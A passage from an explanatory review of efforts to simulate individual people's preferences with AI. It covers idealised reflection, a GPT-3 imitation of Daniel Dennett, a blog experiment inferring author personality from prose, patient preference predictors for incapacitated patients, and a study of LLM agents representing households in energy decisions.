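Perhaps most reasonable procedures would lead Hannah to the same view. Ideal reflection would remove the differences between the two Hannahs that come from bad reasoning. If she gave both books equal weight, she would finish at 5 whichever she read first. But giving them equal weight is itself a choice, because one book may be mainly about safety and the other about privacy, and Carlsmith argues that even complete knowledge of the facts wouldn't tell her how much each should matter.

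Whether reflection converges is partly an empirical question, but the experiments on simulations don't answer it. HugAgent's participants reacted to hypothetical situations in a questionnaire, and HorizonBench's survey compared ratings two weeks apart, so both test short-term changes rather than long reflection. Researchers could test a modest version of convergence by giving people the same arguments in different orders over several months and measuring whether their views ended up closer together. Even a clear result would be weak evidence of what people with enhanced minds would conclude after centuries of thought.

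A second reply is that partial agreement may be enough. "Bald" is a useful word even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald man may have. Carlsmith accepts that most of a person's possible idealised selves might agree on a good deal, and that few of them would want to fill the universe with helium. If nine in ten possible Hannahs wanted strict limits on who can watch the footage, that would be a fairly good reason to set such limits, even if they were split on the cameras themselves. Yudkowsky's later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes his proposal similarly, as combining the many stable views that humanity could reach and acting on what has the most coherent support among them. In 2004 he had already accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, and was content with any endpoint that left people with a good place to live.

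This reply works best for avoiding disasters. It helps less when the possible selves are evenly divided, or when the sampling method favours one side. Someone still has to decide which procedures are reasonable before counting how many lead to the same conclusion.

Reflection can also proceed in small steps. Hannah might first want to be rested, then to know the main facts, then to talk to people who disagree with her, choosing each step after finishing the last. Each version of her approves only a slightly better-informed successor, so none has to trust a superhuman Hannah she can't understand. This is probably the most practical reply, and it resembles what thoughtful people already do. But the result still depends on the order of the steps, and a long series of small changes, each of which she approved, could take her somewhere the original Hannah would have rejected.

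Carlsmith thinks people can treat their idealised selves as advisers and choose how much authority to give them. A simulation could help by showing Hannah several views she might come to hold and what would lead her to each. But reading the predictions could influence her, just as false reports of people's earlier answers shifted their political opinions in Strandberg and colleagues' experiment. If she then adopted one of those views, it would be hard to tell whether the simulation had predicted her change of mind or caused it.

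## Simulating one particular person: case studies and uses

Studies of a thousand people show how well simulations work on average. Someone simulating one philosopher, patient or customer needs to know whether that particular simulation is accurate, which is harder to test.

### The Dennett model

Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser made an early attempt to simulate the philosopher Daniel Dennett by fine-tuning GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on his writings. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model to each question without picking the best ones. Readers saw all five answers and tried to choose Dennett's. The scores below come from Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*.

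| Readers | Number of people | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 out of 10 | 51% |
| Visitors from Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 | 48% |
| Other online participants | 98 | 1.2 out of 5 | 24% |
| Random guessing | – | – | 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80% right. None of the experts or blog visitors got all ten right, and only one person got nine. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own, but on average they chose Dennett's answer 51% of the time and each of the model's answers about 12% of the time.

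Most of the online participants had probably never read Dennett, so their score shows only that GPT-3 could write like a philosopher. The experts' score is better evidence that it could write like Dennett. They would presumably have rejected an answer that defended an immaterial soul, so the model's answers must often have contained views that Dennett could have held. But he had published on such topics for decades, so the model could do well by restating his old positions.

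The quiz also didn't measure whether the model's answers agreed with Dennett's. Four answers that contradicted one another could each have fooled someone. Testing whether the model could predict his views would have required experts to compare its positions with his, preferably on questions he had never written about. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can ask him new questions.

### Project Hyperion

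In Dan Simmons's novel *Hyperion*, superintelligent machines rebuild the poet John Keats from his writing. In *Project Hyperion Part I*, the blogger philosophybear hopes that this will one day be possible. Philosophybear's much more modest 2026 experiment measured how much of an author's personality a computer can recover from their prose, but did not produce a simulation of anyone.

The blogger took 199 English authors born between 1830 and 1880, with about 12 books each, and picked 15 random passages from each book. One program, designed to identify who wrote a text, turned the passages into 512 numbers that mostly describe style. Another produced 384 numbers that describe meaning. The authors are dead and can't take a personality test, so Claude Opus 4.8 estimated their scores on six traits, including emotionality and honesty-humility, from what it knew about them. The blogger then trained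 a regression to predict these scores from the numbers and tested it on authors left out of the training.

After a correction for noise, the predictions accounted for 68% of the variation in Claude's scores for emotionality. The blogger doubted that this result was real, and later added that the correction was faulty and had substantially inflated most of the results.

A bigger problem is that Claude had read the novels, and so had the biographers it learned from. If readers assume that a sentimental novelist was an emotional person, then Claude's score and the regression will agree, whatever the novelist was really like. When Claude had to give reasons for its emotionality scores, it often cited the books, and the regression explained almost a quarter less of the variation in the new scores. Claude also rated Eden Phillpotts, who allegedly abused his daughter, slightly above average for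 honesty-humility. The blogger suspects that the allegation came out too late to affect his reputation. So the experiment shows that prose can predict how later generations see an author, which may differ from what the author was like.

Another set of tests avoided this problem by using Reddit, where the blogger could see which forums people had joined. The program read only what they had written in other forums. In one test, the blogger also removed posts from political forums, then gave the program one member of a socialist forum and one member of a forum for casual conversation. It picked out the socialist 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 76% of the time with coffee and tea drinkers, and 54% of the time with people from Melbourne and Sydney.

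These comparisons used groups of roughly equal size. If only 2% of Reddit users belonged to the socialist forum, a cut-off that labelled 80% of members and 80% of non-members correctly would be wrong about more than 90% of the people it flagged as socialists. Age, nationality and education may also explain much of the program's success, as the blogger accepts. Even a perfect score would only place someone in a group, whereas a simulation also has to capture how that person differs from the group's other members.

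The blogger nevertheless expects future methods to recover much more, because whatever matters most to a person should affect their behaviour most and so show most clearly in their writing. That is plausible for an obsession, but less so for convictions that a family shares and rarely mentions. The experiment does not test the claim. The blogger worked alone with a language model's help, did not register the analyses in advance, and warns readers not to rely on the results. The blogger suggests that a better study would predict people's answers to questions such as how much they give to charity.

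### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't choose a treatment, so someone else, usually a relative, must. In many countries that person is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that decision is the right one to follow). A simulation can help only with the factual question. If nobody can answer it, doctors and relatives usually aim for what is best for the patient's welfare.

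*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people don't write down their wishes in advance, and that the documents of those who do often don't cover the situation that arises.

Researchers test how well relatives can predict a patient's wishes by asking people who can still decide for themselves what they would want in imaginary medical situations, then having their relatives predict the answers. The relatives' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), which cites a 2006 review. Chance would give 50% on a yes-or-no question, though *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* states that relatives do no better than chance. Predicting the most common answer for everyone can be more accurate than asking relatives. If 70% of people would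 refuse a treatment, for example, predicting refusal for everyone would be right 70% of the time.

Talking about these decisions beforehand may not help much. In research cited by *I Wish I Knew*, relatives who had discussed the patient's wishes were less likely to say they didn't know, but were not clearly more accurate.

Relatives' own values can also keep them from choosing what the patient would want. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study in which relatives' values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence their recommendations. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that loving relatives may refuse to let a patient die even when they know the patient would want to, and that others may be thinking of an inheritance.

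### Predicting a patient's wishes

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the patient preference predictor that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient would want.

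Suppose John can't communicate after a stroke, and 65% of similar men in the survey would refuse a feeding tube. The predictor would estimate a 65% chance that John would refuse, and would give the same estimate for any other man with his characteristics. Critics objected that this fails to respect John's autonomy, because his age and religion are not his reasons for wanting anything.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead to fine-tune a language model on material specific to John, such as his emails, health records, interviews and past choices. Its output could also include reasons. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a later paper by the same group, gives the example of a 1990 email in which John says he would never want to be kept alive in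 the state of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke.

By April 2026 the group had not finished a prototype. The closest test came from Starke, Jox and colleagues, two of whom had criticised the proposal. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to build three models that predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, one used the kind of information in health records, and one used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's wishes more accurately than those people's partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

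How impressive that is depends on how many of the participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, the best model would be less than six percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The models were also trained on other people's answers to the same question, which the partners had never seen. Even the demographic model beat the partners, so doing better than a partner doesn't require knowing much about the individual.

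Earp and colleagues hope that long interviews will make simulations much more accurate. They cite the 85% that Park and colleagues reported for simulations based on interviews, and say this would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers when retested, so it isn't comparable with the relatives' 68%. It also doesn't show whether a simulation would predict John's answers to medical questions better than his daughter would.

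### Objections and replies

A personalised model of John may still answer as a typical person would. Starke and Jox warned that such a model could default to the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that the right kind of fine-tuning might solve. To test whether fine-tuning had worked, researchers could replace John's emails with another patient's, as Chen, Xu and colleagues did with app users' histories, and see whether the model's answers changed.

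*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma, which the 1990 email illustrates. If John's family have the email, they can read it without a model's help, and if he never wrote anything like it, a model's prediction would be a guess based on his messages about other things. The dilemma is weaker when the evidence exists but nobody has found it, since a model can search far more of John's writing than a relative could. In that case, the email may be more useful to the family than the model's prediction, because they can judge whether he meant it.

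John may also have changed his mind since 1990. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Such changes can also mislead relatives and make written instructions out of date, and Earp and colleagues point out that a predictor could at least use messages from the past few weeks. But more recent data can't settle which wishes should count. A woman who once wrote that she would rather die than live with dementia may now have it and seem content. Earp and colleagues want to predict what patients wanted when they were last able to decide for themselves, but accept that patients' present attitudes may also deserve weight.

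*Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises existing models for ignoring the setting, the time and the patient's relationships. For example, someone might accept a ventilator for three days but not for three months, or want to stay alive until a daughter arrives from abroad.

Nobody can check a prediction for a patient who dies without recovering. Illness may also change patients who do recover, so what they say afterwards may differ from what they would have said before. Earp and colleagues reply that this uncertainty affects every method, and that researchers should compare predictors with relatives on the same hypothetical situations. They also suggest studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. A model could make predictions from older records, and researchers could compare these with what the patients say just before losing that ability and, if they recover,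 afterwards.

These tests would measure whether the model predicts what people say they would choose, but Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that it should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values. If a patient refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, Earp and colleagues would not want the model to rule out intravenous drugs. A model that correctly predicted the refusal would still identify the wrong treatment. As with Leo's missed runs, someone has to decide that the fear is a lapse.

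People can also make the same choice for very different reasons. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes to both historical mistrust and cultural differences. A predictor could learn this pattern without distinguishing a patient who wants every chance of survival from one who fears that doctors will give up too early. A conversation with a trusted doctor might change the second patient's mind but not the first's.

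### Who may speak for the patient

Several critics worry that a prediction would carry too much authority. A family facing a painful choice may find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer, and relatives who disagree may feel they have to prove the model wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families should be free to ignore the predictor, and that relatives and doctors should remain responsible for the decision. They add that disagreement could be useful if it makes relatives explain their reasons and perhaps notice that they are thinking of their own needs.

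Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a predictor should be shown to be more accurate than relatives before anyone uses it to question their judgement or settle their disputes. Even then, accuracy might not be enough. John may have asked his daughter to decide because he trusts her and wants the choice to be hers, knowing she might guess wrong. If he had instead asked his doctors to use the predictor, Earp and colleagues think they should do so by default.

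Earp and colleagues would like people to choose in advance which records a predictor may use, since someone might share their health records but not their private messages. If a patient never gave permission, a relative could consent, or the predictor could use only public posts, which would probably make it less accurate. Posts written for an audience may also misrepresent the patient, although Earp and colleagues note that people can perform for others when planning their medical care too.

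Two other critics, Ballantyne and Style, suggested a use that avoids many of these problems. The predictor could draft a patient's written instructions while the patient is still well enough to correct them. The patient would approve the final version, so its authority would come from them rather than from the model.

### Agents that act for a living person

That safeguard works only if people notice when a description of them is wrong. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, studied 12 people in the UK who each helped to design an agent to represent them in decisions about household energy. The process had four steps:

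1. Participants answered questions about their values, personality, home and attitudes, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description.
2. In an interview, they corrected the description and added to it. One wanted the agent to know that she would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows".
3. Participant and agent responded to three energy scenarios. If the responses differed significantly, the participant's comments went into the description and the agent tried again.
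4. Later, both responded separately to new scenarios, and the participants did not see how their agents had done.

Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. But on the new scenarios, some agents took the same side as their owner every time, while others almost never did. The agents did best when most participants gave similar answers, which is when predicting an owner's answer requires the least information about that owner.

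The agents also differed from people in consistent ways. Some participants had no preference, but the agents always took a side and usually took it more strongly. When a question asked for a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its owner disagreed about this proposal, the agent was in favour and the owner against. The owners worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents cited the benefits to the grid. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents had to rely on general principles.

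Corrections did not always carry over to new cases. One participant opposed cheaper "social" energy tariffs for struggling households, preferring other kinds of help, and the agent's description was changed to include this. In the later survey, the agent opposed a proposal involving such a tariff, but the participant was neutral.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests reasons why it might make people trust the agents too much. Participants mostly saw their agents succeed, because the interview gave them a chance to fix failures. People tend to find general statements surprisingly personal when they believe the statements are about them (the Barnum effect), and they like things they have helped to make. The descriptions were also flattering.

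Sometimes the person's view shifted towards the agent's. One participant wanted social tariffs to vary by time of day, partly so that people would not sit watching television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would find it hard to shift their power use to other times. The participant accepted this and said the agent had captured "everything that I would want". Like the man in Yun and colleagues' study who changed his mind after reading a model's reasoning, this participant may have learned something or may just have been persuaded.

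The study is evidence that people can trust an inaccurate agent, but weaker evidence that they trusted it because they helped design it. Fell had no comparison group of people given ready-made agents, who might have trusted them just as much. Twelve participants are also too few for precise estimates. Most had no firm views on the subject, so their own answers might have changed if Fell had asked them again. A larger study could randomly assign people to edit their agent or receive it ready-made, then compare trust and accuracy on new questions.

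If the pattern holds more widely, its effects could be large without any owner noticing. Suppose an electricity company asks 10,000 agents whether to slow down car charging, and most approve although most of their owners would object. Each owner sees only one decision, which the agent can justify with reasons that sound like the owner's own. Only someone who compared many agents with their owners would see that the errors are all in the same direction.

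All participants preferred to start with an agent that gave advice and acted only with their explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more freedom as they came to trust it. Some were wary of agents provided by energy suppliers. Most were willing to let researchers, companies and government use their agents, and would give general consent as long as they were told about each use and could opt out.

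Fell suggests limiting agents to the kinds of decision on which they have been shown to match their owners, and presenting them as well-informed advisers instead of copies. But owners would still have to check the advice, and part of the appeal for these participants was not having to think about energy tariffs at all.
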